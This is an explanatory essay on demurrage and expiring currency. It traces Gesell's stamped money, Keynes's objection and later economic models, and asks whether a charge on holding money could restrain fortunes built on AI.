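# Demurrage and expiring currency as a check on wealth concentration from AI

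## How money can be made to lose value, and why AI raises the question

Demurrage is a regular charge on holding money, so a balance shrinks at a known rate until its owner spends or lends it. The word comes from shipping, where a charterer who keeps a vessel past the agreed time pays demurrage to the shipowner. Silvio Gesell, a German merchant who worked for years in Argentina, applied the idea to banknotes in the early twentieth century. He thought that money that never spoils gives its holder an unfair advantage over anyone with perishable goods to sell, and that a small weekly charge would remove the advantage. Several towns tried versions of his plan during the Great Depression, most famously Wörgl in Austria. Expiring money is a harsher measure, in which a note, voucher or digital balance becomes worthless after a set date. Both can be called "decaying currency".

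Towns and governments have issued money that loses value mostly to encourage spending. Such money might also be one way to limit the concentration of wealth from advanced AI. If machines come to do much of the work, a large part of the income may go to the people who own them. Whether the money could limit their fortunes depends on exactly what loses value and what those fortunes consist of.

### What a year does to 1,000 units

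Gesell proposed a charge of 0.1% a week, which would reduce 1,000 units of currency held for a year to 1,000 × 0.999^52, or about 949 units. Wörgl charged 1% a month, which would leave 1,000 × 0.99^12, or about 886. Holders of paper money usually paid by buying stamps and sticking them to their notes to keep them valid. A year of stamps costs slightly more than the losses calculated above (52 units at Gesell's rate, 120 at Wörgl's) because each stamp is priced as a fraction of the note's full face value, not of a shrinking balance.

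Money with an expiry date instead loses all its value at once. A voucher for 1,000 units that expires on 30 June still buys 1,000 units' worth of goods that afternoon and nothing the next morning, so its holder loses nothing by waiting until the last day to spend it.

If inflation is 5% over a year, 1,000 units of cash kept in a drawer are still 1,000 units, but they buy only what about 952 would have bought at the start.

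One formula covers all of these cases. Let *d* be the share of the balance that decays over the year and *p* the rise in prices. Each unit then keeps a real value of

(1 − *d*) / (1 + *p*).

For a charge *c* due *n* times a year, *d* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*, which gives 5.1% for Gesell's rate and 11.4% for Wörgl's. For expiring money, *d* is zero until the expiry date and one afterward. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 units and adds a bank account with a negative interest rate of half a percent.

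| What the person holds | Units left after a year | Real value if prices rise 5% | Real value if prices fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary banknotes | 1,000 | 952 | 1,111 |
| Account at −0.5% a year | 995 | 948 | 1,106 |
| Gesell's 0.1% a week | 949 | 904 | 1,055 |
| Wörgl's 1% a month | 886 | 844 | 985 |
| Voucher past its date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters for the history of the idea because prices fell steeply in the Depression. When prices are falling, demurrage makes hoarding costly only if the charge is higher than the rate at which prices fall, although advocates often make the claim without that condition. If prices were dropping by 10% a year, hoarded notes would still have gained purchasing power at Gesell's rate and lost a little at Wörgl's.

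A negative interest rate shrinks bank balances in the same way as demurrage, but demurrage also applies to banknotes. Depositors can therefore avoid a negative rate by withdrawing cash and locking it away. Sales of safes rose in Japan when rates there went below zero.

Inflation and demurrage affect debts differently. If you lend 1,000 units for a year without interest and prices rise 5%, the money you get back buys only what 952 units bought when you made the loan, and the borrower gains what you lose. Under demurrage with steady prices, you get back 1,000 units at their full value, because whoever held the notes in the meantime paid the charge. Inflation cuts the value of every sum fixed in money, including wages, pensions and bonds, while demurrage is charged only on holding money. This is why Gesell expected people to lend what they did not want to spend.

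### Money is a small part of wealth

Wealth is everything a person owns, less what they owe. It includes houses, land, businesses, bonds and company shares as well as money, and for rich people money is usually a small part of the total. If money makes up a fraction *m* of someone's wealth and loses a fraction *d* of its value each year, they lose *m* × *d* of their wealth in a year.

If a charge at Gesell's rate covered bank balances, a hypothetical nurse with a car worth 10,000 and 10,000 in the bank would pay about 507 a year, or 2.5% of the nurse's total wealth. A hypothetical founder of an AI company worth 10 billion, with 10 million in the bank and the rest in shares, would pay about 507,000, or 0.005% of the founder's wealth. The nurse would lose five hundred times as much in proportion to wealth. If the founder's shares rose by 10% over the year, the gain would make up the charge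 in under five hours.

The founder can also buy more shares the day before the charge begins. The nurse has less room to do so, because the bank balance has to cover rent and groceries.

### The argument that AI concentrates wealth

A country's income goes partly to people who work and partly to people who own things. Economists call the owners' part the capital share. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) raise two worries about artificial general intelligence (AI that, with robots, can do nearly any human job). The first is that it could take away many people's jobs and leave anyone without savings with no way to live. The second is that, even if many well-paid jobs remain, the capital share may rise greatly, and inequality would tend to rise with it.

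*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, shows how this could happen with a model that divides the economy into tasks. It assumes that firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, machines become cheaper for more tasks, and firms shift spending from wages to equipment and software. The paper follows three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, output is 32% higher, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

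The economist Alex Tabarrok finds this less alarming than it sounds. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he points out that 45% of an economy that is a third larger is almost exactly the same amount as 60% of the smaller one, so workers as a group earn what they would have earned anyway. His earlier post, *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), shows that ten years of growth at 5% instead of 2% would let labour's share fall to about 45% with no loss of total labour income.

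This is a good answer to the fear that workers will become poorer, at least on average, though in the extreme scenario wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been and other wages are 34% higher. It does little to answer the fear of concentration, because the gains go to owners. Suppose output without AI is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. In the extreme scenario output is 132, and workers still get about 60 while owners get 55%, or about 73, which is roughly 80% more than they would get without AI.

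A shift of income from labour to capital is also a shift from poor to rich, because shareholdings are far more unequal than wages. It would not concentrate wealth if everyone owned an equal share of every company. Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 80% of capital income and 30% of wages. If capital's share of all income is 40%, they take half of the total. If it rises to 55%, they take 57.5%, even if share ownership doesn't change. Rich households save much of any extra income, so a good part of the gain goes into more assets.

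In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider the limiting case of an economy in which machines can do essentially all valuable work. Labour then loses most of its economic importance, and income concentration "may reach extreme levels". They also show that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the maximum revenue from a wage tax falls towards zero as a share of output. Governments that rely on taxing work would lose revenue just when they most needed it, which is one reason to look at unfamiliar policy tools.

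In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make the boldest version of the forecast. They argue that once robots can replace all labour, inequality will grow without bound unless governments redistribute. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises, which include that humans go on owning the capital, that states respect property claims of any size, and that no one redistributes much for a very long time. He also asks why it should matter that somebody else owns a galaxy if ordinary people live in great comfort. The best reply, which he accepts, is that enough wealth gives its owners power. Trammell and Ho also worry that where capital produces nearly everything, the wealthiest could gain undue political influence.

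### Doubts about speed and size

Workers' share of American income has fallen to a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains behind the fall largely came before the AI boom, so the fall should not be attributed to AI. The 52.8 percent figure also uses a different measure from the 60% in the Anthropic paper, so it does not mean that the extreme scenario is halfway here. Daco does expect concentration, because big firms tend to capture the first gains from a new technology. In the 1990s those gains later spread to other firms and into wages, but Roytburg cautions that AI may not follow the same timetable.

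Other economists doubt that labour's share will collapse. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas expects a gradual transition in which people keep an edge in jobs that require physical presence, personal trust or a human to be legally responsible. Labour's share might then fall less, and only in certain sectors. In a later essay in *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the timing depends on how well AI agents work together as well as on how skilled each one is. Introducing the essay, Imas remarked that the wider economy so far seems "almost remarkably unchanged" and predicted that the effects would probably appear in wages before employment.

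Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations, which change slowly, will set the pace. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs will become radically different. These arguments about speed offer only limited reassurance about wealth concentration. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so founders can become very rich long before most offices have changed how they work.

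In theory, the owners' gains also might not last. In standard long-run models, as Korinek and colleagues explain, firms can always build more machines, so competition among the machines' owners brings the return on capital back to its usual level and workers receive the gains as higher wages. Between now and 2030, capital cannot expand that fast, so owners keep part of the gains. The long-run result depends on production still needing people for something, because more machines then make those people more valuable. If machines can do everything, more machines just mean more income for their owners, and the forecasts of Korinek and Lockwood and of Trammell and Patel become relevant. Much of the disagreement is about whether production will still need people.

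### Idle money and owned shares

AI could also affect spending, which is more closely linked to decaying money. In a simple model, Imas assumes that workers spend 90% of any extra income and that owners, who already have most of what they want, spend 20%. AI then cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 5% and prices by 30%. The average share of extra income that people spend falls from 62% to 23.5%. Output falls from 100 to about 52 because too few people with money want to buy, even though the machines could produce far more.

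Normally interest rates would fall until firms borrowed the unspent savings and invested them. The slump lasts only if something keeps rates from falling far enough. Cash can do this, because few people will lend at a loss when they can hold banknotes that keep their face value. Demurrage on cash would let rates fall further. Imas, however, considers the conditions for an outright slump too extreme to be likely, and doubts that cheaper borrowing would help much when workers have no income to spend. Imas thinks a better remedy would be a sovereign wealth fund, a public pool of investments that pays people part of its returns.

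Economists who worry about concentration tend to favor tools that deal with capital directly. Trammell and Ho compare cash payments to everyone, free public services, public wealth funds and grants of shares to each citizen. Korinek and Lockwood consider options ranging from consumption taxes to a yearly tax on the capital of AI systems, which would apply in the distant case where those systems themselves absorb much of the economy's resources. In their simplest model, the best rate for that tax is about 4%, close to Gesell's charge on banknotes, though it falls on AI capital rather than money. Trammell and Patel raise the idea of requiring the very rich to spend a minimum amount, which would work somewhat like an expiry date on their fortunes. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could define "spending" well enough to enforce the rule, and that it would cause enormous waste.

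A charge on money does not apply directly to an AI founder's shares. If it limits large fortunes, it must do so indirectly, perhaps through interest rates and share prices, or through how the issuer uses the proceeds. The narrow question is therefore whether a charge on money can restrain fortunes that people hold as shares.

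## Gesell's case for decaying money and Keynes's objection

Silvio Gesell thought that a small charge on banknotes would reduce the income from every other kind of property. He estimated that houses, factories, railways and ships were worth at least a hundred times as much as a country's money, but he held that they earn interest only because money does. If he was right, the charge would reduce the income of a factory owner who kept no banknotes. It might also reduce the income of someone whose fortune consists of shares in a company that owns data centres.

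### Why the holder of money can wait

Gesell argues in *The Natural Economic Order* (1958; first published in German in 1916) that money has an advantage over goods because it does not decay. Potatoes rot, iron rusts, and newspapers go out of date. Even goods that keep well need space and someone to look after them, while a gold coin or a banknote keeps for years at no cost. So when a farmer and a merchant cannot agree on a price, the merchant can keep his money and lose nothing while the farmer's crop deteriorates. Gesell thought this let people with money buy goods below their true price or charge for lending.

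In a later chapter, *How Free-Money Will Be Judged*, Gesell compares the owner of money to a man who keeps the toll gate on a bridge between two halves of a market. The keeper made none of the goods that cross, but he can take a share of everything because nobody can trade without the bridge. Gesell called this toll "basic interest". He put it at 4% to 5% a year and believed it had stayed there for thousands of years. Dillard (1942), in *Silvio Gesell's Monetary Theory of Social Reform*, summarises the theory as the claim that interest is a payment to prevent people from hoarding money.

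Gesell then extended the argument from money to property. Suppose someone with $10,000 can always earn 5% by financing trade. She will build a house instead only if the rent, after upkeep, brings in at least $500 a year. If houses become so plentiful that rents fall below this level, building stops and builders lose their jobs. Fires, decay and population growth then make houses scarce again until rents recover. If rents rise well above this level, new building brings them back down. The return on houses, ships and factories therefore keeps coming back to basic interest. Gesell thought this also kept factories scarce, which left more workers than jobs and kept wages low.

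Gesell tested the idea by imagining a plague that kills three-quarters of humanity. With four houses for every tenant and four factories for every gang of workers, rents and profits would vanish. Money would still earn interest, he thought, because the survivors would need it to trade. He also recalled La Plata in Argentina, where people lived rent-free in the finest houses during the slump of 1890 to 1895 because the owners could not get enough rent to cover repairs.

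The toll gate comparison is also the weak point of the theory. A gatekeeper can charge because there is only one bridge, but money has many owners, and a lender who asks 5% could lose borrowers to one who asks 4%. Gesell insisted that lenders could not compete with each other. Keynes later found this part of the theory incomplete.

### The stamps and the Currency Office

Gesell illustrated the weekly charge with a $100 note that had a dated space for every week of the year. Whoever held the note on a Wednesday would have to add a ten-cent stamp from the post office. At the end of the year, when the note carried $5.20 in stamps, the government would exchange it for a new one. People could also use the stamps as small change.

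Under Gesell's plan, a National Currency Office would issue the notes and keep a price index steady. It would make no loans, take no deposits and not redeem notes for gold. When prices fell, it would print notes and give them to the treasury, which would collect that much less in tax. If 1,000 million were due in taxes and the Office issued 100 million, everyone's bill would fall by 10%. When prices rose, the Office could usually do nothing, because the charge would remove about 5% of the money each year. If that was too slow, the government could raise taxes and burn the proceeds. Keeping prices steady would also prevent deflation from cancelling out the charge.

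Gesell expected the stamps to bring in 200 to 300 million marks a year in Germany before 1914. He called this revenue an accidental and comparatively insignificant by-product. He planned for redistribution to come from the charge's effect on interest, not from taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor.

People could avoid the charge by spending their notes or by lending them, and lending was the part that mattered for wealth. A savings bank would still repay deposits in full. Gesell compared this to a neighbour who borrows a sack of potatoes and gives back fresh ones a year later. But the bank would have to find a borrower quickly, because it would pay the charge on any notes left in its till. In Gesell's imagined future, a cashier counts the idle notes every Saturday and writes off the week's loss, and the bank recovers the cost by paying depositors less interest.

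A saver would lend at 0% because keeping the notes would lose about 5% a year. Banks would therefore keep lending, and builders would keep building, as interest rates fell from 4% to 3% and eventually to zero. Rents would then cover only repairs, taxes, insurance and depreciation, so the owner would recover the cost of the house over its life but earn nothing more.

Gesell thought ordinary savers would be better off without interest. In his example, a worker who earns $1,000 a year and saves $100 of it has $3,024 after twenty years at 4%. He supposed that wages would double without interest, so the worker could save $1,100 a year and end up with $22,000. He gives little support for the doubling, but his argument does not need it. At 0%, the worker would match the $3,024 by saving about $151 a year, so a 5% rise in income would be enough if the worker saved all of it.

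For a person living on a fortune, no rise in wages makes up for the lost interest. A million dollars at 5% pays $50,000 a year forever, but at 0%, spending $50,000 a year uses it up in twenty years. Gesell wrote that rentiers, people who live on income from property, would have to live on their capital until it was gone.

Gesell did not object to unequal earnings. He wanted everyone to keep the full proceeds of their own work and to compete without the privileges that land and money confer. Some of his reasons were eugenic, since he hoped that fair competition would let people with better inherited abilities raise more children. The economic argument does not depend on this hope, but the hope explains why he attacked income from ownership and not high incomes from talent.

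### Why free money needed free land

Gesell always presented free money with a second reform, free land, under which the public would own all land and lease it to users. He planned to divide the rents among mothers in proportion to the number of their children.

Gesell paired stamped money with land reform because land, like gold, does not decay, and nobody can build more of it. New houses can push down the rent on old ones, but there is no such remedy for a good field or a plot in the middle of a city. Someone who wanted to avoid the stamps could buy land and live on the rent. Gesell has a ruined moneylender point out that he could always have exchanged his money for land and become a landlord.

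Free money alone would have given landowners a large gain. In *How Free-Money Will Be Judged*, Gesell works out the price of a field that brings in $1,000 a year. At 5% interest, the field sells for $20,000, the sum that would earn $1,000 a year. If interest falls to 1%, buyers will pay $100,000 for the same field with the same crop. As interest approaches zero, the price is limited only by how long buyers are willing to wait to recover it. Free land removes this gain by taking land off the market.

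Gesell admitted that savers could also invest abroad. If houses in Germany earned nothing while houses in France still paid interest, he wrote, German savers would build in France, so no country could abolish interest alone.

### What Keynes accepted

Gesell's followers sent copies of his books to John Maynard Keynes in the years after the First World War. Keynes thought Gesell a crank until he reached similar conclusions independently. In chapter 23 of his *General Theory* of 1936, Keynes praised him over several pages and predicted that people would learn more from the spirit of Gesell than from that of Marx. He agreed that the interest rate on money limits how much capital a society builds, and he called the idea behind stamped money "sound".

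Keynes also thought that Gesell had only half a theory. Gesell had explained that interest on money cannot fall below zero because people can always keep the notes, but he had not explained why it stays above zero. Keynes's explanation was the liquidity premium, the advantage people see in holding something they can spend or sell at once when the future is uncertain. Lenders demand interest for giving up that advantage.

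Earlier in the same book, Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, had set out a way to compare everything a saver might hold. Each asset has a yield *q*, a carrying cost *c* and a liquidity premium *l*, and its total return is

*q* − *c* + *l*.

A house has a yield and hardly any liquidity premium. Stored wheat has only a cost. Money has no yield and almost no cost, but its liquidity premium is large. The table applies the formula to invented figures, in percent a year, and leaves out expected changes in price.

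| What a saver can hold | Yield | Carrying cost | Liquidity premium | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, while houses are scarce | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Stored wheat | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Ordinary banknotes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Banknotes with Gesell's stamps | 0 | 5.2 | 4 | −1.2 |
| Bank deposit without a charge | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gold | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

As people build more houses, the return on houses falls from 6%. Building stops when the return reaches 4%, because savers then prefer to hold ordinary banknotes. Gesell's stamps cut the return on notes from 4% to −1.2%, which would let the return on houses fall to zero if savers had no other alternative. But bank deposits still return 3.5%, so building stops there. If the government removes that option, building stops at 2%, the return on gold.

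In chapter 23 of *The General Theory*, Keynes objected that money differs from other assets only in having a larger liquidity premium. If banknotes lost that premium, "a long series of substitutes would step into their shoes". He listed bank money, debts at call (loans the lender can recall at any time), foreign money, jewellery and precious metals. He added that land had probably played the same part in earlier times, though Gesell's plan to nationalise land would have prevented this.

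An asset on this list can hold up the interest rate for long only if people cannot easily make more of it when its price rises. Wheat cannot do this because farmers would grow more. Gold is hard to produce in greater quantity, and Keynes thought it might go on setting the limit even in a country whose own money was paper.

Keynes still thought a modest version of the plan might be workable if the charge also fell on at least some bank money. He considered a charge of 5.2% a year too high for the conditions of the time. He thought it should equal the interest rate minus the return on capital that would go with full employment. If lenders wanted 4% and the economy could reach full employment only by building things that returned 1%, the charge should be 3%. The authorities would have to find the right figure by trial and error.

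### Anwar's reply, and whether legal tender matters

Ahmed Anwar, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, has defended Gesell in a series of discussion papers. *From Keynes' Liquidity Preference to Gesell's Basic Interest* (2020) claims that Keynes was mistaken about the defects. *Theories of Interest and their relation to the Gesell-Keynes Theory* (2026) presents the two men as agreeing that capital would accumulate until its return was close to zero if money did not compete with it for people's savings, but disagreeing about the cure.

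Anwar separates money held for payments from money held as savings. The need for payment money hardly changes with interest rates, but when rates are low people put more and more of their savings into money. Keynes wanted the central bank to supply that extra money, and the government to invest when private firms would not. A charge on money removes the demand for it as savings without affecting payments. Anwar thinks Keynes overlooked this possibility because he assumed that the return on holding money must always equal the return on lending it. The two returns need not be equal, and for most goods they are not. For example, people who expect no profit from storing wheat eat it instead of storing it for a lower return.

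Gesell considered something close to Keynes's remedy, but he thought that if the issuer kept creating money for people to save, they would one day lose confidence in it and all try to spend it at once. Anwar (2026), in *Begetting Silvio Gesell in the Modern Economy*, concedes that governments have managed paper money this way since 1971 without the collapse Gesell predicted. He credits trust in central banks and treasuries, which he believes rising public debt is eroding. A prediction that has not come true in 55 years is weak support for the theory, although Anwar is right that money has failed in several countries with less trusted institutions, such as Argentina and Zimbabwe.

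Anwar accepts that people would move savings into substitutes such as gold, art and cryptocurrencies. He relies on Gesell's answer that if everyone saved in gold, its price would soar in good years and crash in bad ones, when everyone needed to sell. Gesell was sure people would not repeat the experiment. Anwar adds that a crash would hurt only the owners of those assets, because the money people use for wages and shopping would be separate.

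His modern design also deals with one item on Keynes's list, bank deposits. Everyone would have an account with a public issuing office, which would charge 5% a year on the balance. Banks would have to back every deposit in full with this money, so they could not create deposits that escaped the charge. The office would share the proceeds equally. If the average balance were 4,000, everyone would receive 200 a year, and a person holding 1,000 would pay 50 and gain 150 overall.

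Neither Gesell nor Keynes directly asks how much depends on legal tender, the money that creditors must accept by law. Gesell planned to let people keep their gold but end its legal-tender status after one to three months. Courts and tax offices would then refuse it. Anyone who insisted on payment in gold would have to weigh and test each coin and find a buyer for it.

This would make gold less convenient. Keynes wrote that money owes much of its liquidity premium to debts and wages being fixed in it. Gold loses that advantage if every tax bill, rent and wage is in free money, and so does a cryptocurrency whose owner must sell at the day's price before paying the rent. But most of the things on Keynes's list never had legal-tender status. Nobody could settle a debt by handing over a necklace, and landowners in earlier centuries prized land for its security although they could not buy bread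 with it. People saving for ten years need an asset they can sell when the time comes, even if shopkeepers are not obliged to accept it.

The substitutes might do harm in two ways. The first is that spending falls and people lose their jobs. Gesell and Anwar have the better case here, because when a saver buys a gold bar, the notes go to the seller, who then has to spend or lend them. Rowe (2016), in *Keynesian parables of thrift and hoarding*, similarly argues that excessive saving in the form of money causes recessions while saving in other forms does not, and he thinks economists should follow Gesell over Keynes on this question. The exception is a substitute that people start using for payments. If shops began to accept foreign money or uncharged deposits, hardly anyone would pay the charge. Full backing for deposits prevents this for uncharged deposits, but Anwar's design has no comparable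 answer to foreign money.

The other danger is that interest survives, and here Keynes has the better case. Savers may well prefer gold, which should hold its value and is easy to sell, to a house that earns 1%. Builders then stop before the return on houses reaches zero. Gesell's reply depends on savers learning from the first crash, but people still buy gold even though its price has swung widely since 1971. Anwar himself remarks that communities have given value to NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of things such as pictures. A charge on legal tender would probably lower the floor under interest, by an amount that theory alone cannot settle, but it would not remove it. Evidence of how savers have behaved when their money lost value is more useful on this question than either man's reasoning.

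### Fisher's narrower claim

According to Keynes, the American Irving Fisher was the only academic economist who had recognised the significance of Gesell's idea. Fisher wanted much less from it than Gesell did. His short book *Stamp Scrip* (1933) recommended stamped notes as an emergency measure to get people spending during the Depression. The holder of a one-dollar note would attach a two-cent stamp every week. After a year the stamps would have raised $1.04, enough to redeem the note in ordinary money and cover the cost of printing it, and the note would be withdrawn.

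Fisher's weekly charge was twenty times Gesell's. It suits a note meant to change hands quickly for a year, but it would be a strange basis for a permanent currency. Fisher did not expect the charge to abolish interest, for reasons explained by his own theory of interest.

Anwar illustrates that theory with a fisherman who can catch ten fish a day without a net. If he spends part of today making one, he catches five fish today and sixteen tomorrow. He gives up five fish today and gains six tomorrow, a 20% return that involves no money. Fisher attributed interest to opportunities like this one and to people's reluctance to wait, but Gesell dismissed that kind of explanation.

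Anwar shows that the two theories are closer than Gesell thought. A fisherman who already has nine nets gains little from a tenth, so the return on capital falls as capital grows, and it can fall to about zero if nothing else interferes. But if people value the future less simply because it is the future, they stop saving while capital still earns something. Anwar also notes that technological progress keeps the return above zero in the long run. Improvements keep creating new opportunities to invest, and AI could create many.

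### Interest and monopoly profit in an AI fortune

An AI founder who turns spare cash into shares before the charge begins does what Gesell wanted. He told people with free money to lend it, buy securities or become employers, and he hoped enough of them would do so to end interest on all these investments. The question is how much of the founder's income Gesell would have classed as interest.

Suppose an AI company has data centres and chips worth 100 billion and makes 30 billion a year after paying for staff, electricity and replacement equipment. If ordinary investments earn 5%, then 5 billion of this is interest in Gesell's sense, since anyone with 100 billion could earn it by building similar data centres. The other 25 billion, which economists call monopoly profit, comes from advantages rivals cannot quickly copy, such as a better model, chip design patents, or customers who find it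 troublesome to switch. Some of it may be closer to rent on land, if the company has secured scarce sites with good grid connections.

If free money cut the ordinary return to zero, the owners would lose 5 billion of their 30 billion. They would keep the monopoly profit, and its market value would rise as interest fell, as the price of Gesell's field does. Free land would take the part that comes from scarce sites, because Gesell meant it to cover building plots and mines, but neither of his reforms applies to a trained model.

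Gesell did expect competition to shrink other profits. In his imagined future, regular sales and ready cash make business so simple that any able technician can run a factory, and the manufacturer's profit falls to a technician's salary. He also thought craftsmen could compete with the trusts, the great monopolies of his day, if they no longer had to sell on credit. His argument partly applies to AI. A rival that lacks only money could borrow at 0% and build its own data centres, which would reduce the 25 billion. But cheap loans would not help a rival that lacks the chips, the know-how or the customers, and the leading company could borrow at 0% too.

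The division between the two kinds of income changes over time. An early lead in AI might bring large monopoly profits for a few years, until other companies catch up and the return on data centres becomes ordinary interest. Gesell's mechanism would then apply to more of the owners' income, but much of the fortune would already exist. Even at 0% interest, a person with 100 billion can spend a billion a year for a century.

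His prediction also depends on workers being scarce. In *How Free-Money Will Be Judged*, Gesell explains that returns fall because builders eventually run out of tenants for new houses and employers run out of workers for new factories. The shortage of workers would disappear if machines could do all the work, as the boldest AI forecasts assume. Savers might be eager to get rid of their decaying notes, but companies would still compete to borrow them, and interest would stay well above zero.

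## What economic models predict for asset prices and ownership

Gesell and Keynes disagreed about where people would put their savings if money decayed, and neither could estimate the size of the effect. Later economists modeled the problem with equations that give at least rough estimates of how far interest rates would fall and asset prices would rise.

Suppose a household can earn 4% a year on shares and prices are steady. Money in its current account earns nothing, but it saves the trouble of selling shares whenever a bill arrives. The household adds to the account until the last 100 units save it only about 4 units' worth of trouble a year. If a charge of 5% a year then begins, those last 100 units cost 9 a year to hold, 4 in lost return and 5 in decay. The household moves some of them elsewhere. Economists call this rule the portfolio condition:

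convenience of the last unit of money = *r* + *π* + *σ*,

where *r* is the real return on other assets, *π* is inflation and *σ* is the rate of decay. Fujii (2026), in *The Depreciation–Demurrage Equivalence*, gives the exact cost for a charge taken once a period as (*r* + *σ*)/(1 − *σ*) when prices are steady, which is about 9.5% here.

In the standard growth model of the early 1960s, all saving became physical capital because people had no other asset to hold (HET Website, *Monetary Growth Theory*). Tobin's *Money and Economic Growth* (1965) added money as a second asset. In his model, anything that makes money less attractive shifts savings into machines and buildings, and the return on capital falls as capital becomes more plentiful. Economists call this the Mundell–Tobin effect because Robert Mundell had made a related argument in 1963.

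Davidson (1968), in *Money, Portfolio Balance, Capital Accumulation, and Economic Growth*, objected that Tobin had left out entrepreneurs' demand for new capital. A saver who wants to hold capital buys shares from another saver, which transfers ownership of existing capital and raises the share price. New machines follow only if some firm expects to sell what they would make.

Anwar uses a rule from the economist Kenneth Boulding to show how prices can rise without any new capital. If people want to keep a fixed share of their wealth in money, total wealth equals the stock of money divided by that share. With 100 units of money and a share of 10%, total wealth is 1,000, including 900 in other assets. If a charge on money cuts the share to 8%, total wealth becomes 1,250 and the other assets rise 28% to 1,150. Much of this rise would be ordinary inflation, since goods are among the assets.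 If the issuer withdrew 20 units of money to prevent that, total wealth would stay at 1,000 and the other assets would rise about 2% to 920.

### Gesell's claims in a growth model

In *On 'Rusting' Money*, Rehme (2024) tests four claims from Gesell's book: that a charge on holding money makes it circulate faster; that the charge, combined with new money, raises output and employment; that it makes people better off; and that it benefits workers more than owners of capital. The model has one type of household, which values consumption, the convenience of money and owning capital, a motive Rehme calls "love of wealth". An earlier test by Rösl, which left out this motive, supported only the claim about circulation.

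For the short run, Rehme holds the capital stock, the inflation rate and the money supply fixed and lets spending determine output. All four claims then hold. People spend faster, output rises to meet the spending, and interest falls. With the figures Rehme chose for his long-run simulation, each percentage point of decay lowers the interest rate by about 0.18 points, so Gesell's 5.2% would lower it by about 0.9 points. Wages rise because output is larger and owners take a smaller return from it. The wage result is weaker than it looks, because Rehme drops the usual assumption that competition ties wages and returns to what workers and machines contribute, and he notes that many other divisions of income would fit the same equations.

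For the long run, Rehme restores that assumption and lets the capital stock adjust. A charge on its own then makes money circulate faster, but the other three claims do not hold. Capital, output and wages fall, and the return on capital rises, though these changes are tiny. In his model, raising the charge from 1% to 2% a year cuts households' money holdings by about 15% but the capital stock by only 0.045%.

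Rehme defends Gesell by adding faster money growth, which raises capital and wages in his model as long as there is some decay. Starting from 1% decay and 1% money growth, the issuer would have to raise money growth by eleven percentage points to make up for one extra point of decay, and inflation would go from 2% to 14%. Gesell wanted steady prices, and under that condition his 5.2% charge slightly raises the return on capital in Rehme's equations, from about 7.69% to 7.70%, instead of lowering it as he intended.

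The predicted long-run effect of the charge on capital, including its direction, depends on how a model treats the proceeds from stamps. In Rehme's long-run equations, output equals consumption plus what households spend on stamps, so the stamps use up goods that nobody gets back. If the issuer returned the proceeds to households, that term would disappear and the charge would have no long-run effect on capital.

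Rehme's model is also of limited use for studying AI because it assumes a standard production function in which owners of capital always receive about a third of output. When capital grows, wages and owners' total income rise by the same percentage. Neither monetary policy nor machines that take over workers' tasks can change the long-run division of income in such an economy.

### A charge that makes buyers look harder

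Martin Menner's *"Gesell" Tax and Efficiency of Monetary Exchange* (2010) reports a more favourable result from a search model, in which buyers must make an effort to find sellers. Each household makes one good and wants others. Buyers meet suitable sellers at random, and strangers do not give each other credit, so every purchase needs money. A buyer who searches harder also helps sellers clear their stock, but she ignores this benefit when deciding how hard to search. Buyers as a group therefore search too little, and unsold goods pile up and spoil.

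A charge on money corrects this. Because unspent notes lose part of their value, a buyer gives up less by spending them, so she looks harder for something to buy.

Menner calculated the long-run effects of charges from 0% to 9% a year, combined with inflation rates from slightly below zero to about 7%. With stable prices, output, capital and consumption peak at a charge of around 5%, close to Gesell's figure. Inflation also makes buyers search harder, so the best charge is smaller when prices are rising, and very high rates of either do harm. The welfare result is less certain because it depends on how much people value government spending. If they value it little or not at all, welfare keeps rising with the charge throughout this range. Menner finds that implausible and assumes that they value it more.

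Workers do not clearly gain from a charge on money. In Menner's model, buyers search about 20% harder after a permanent charge begins, and stocks of unsold goods fall by about 30%. Firms at first sell from stock and produce less. Output is eventually higher than before, but employment is lower, because households have invested more and the extra capital replaces labour. Households in the model benefit because they all share in the output and enjoy the free time. Where some households live on wages and others on shares, the same change could widen the gap between them.

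The two models differ because Rehme's households already trade as much as they want, while Menner's don't shop enough to do so. How much a charge helps in practice depends on how far a lack of shopping limits trade. Menner warns that his results may be specific to his model and would like to see versions with banks, several currencies and richer asset markets, where Keynes expected people to look for substitutes for the charged money.

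### What a lower return does to a share price

A fall in interest raises share prices in the same way as it raises the price of Gesell's field. If a company's dividend grows at a steady rate *g* for ever and investors require a return *r*, then

share price = next year's dividend / (*r* − *g*).

If dividends grow at 3% a year (*g*) and investors require a 7% return (*r*), a share costs 25 times its dividend. If *r* falls to 6%, the share costs about 33 times its dividend. A founder whose shares were worth 10 billion now has 13.3 billion, although the company earns no more than before. The shares return less from then on, because their dividend yield falls from 4% to 3% while their growth stays at 3% a year.

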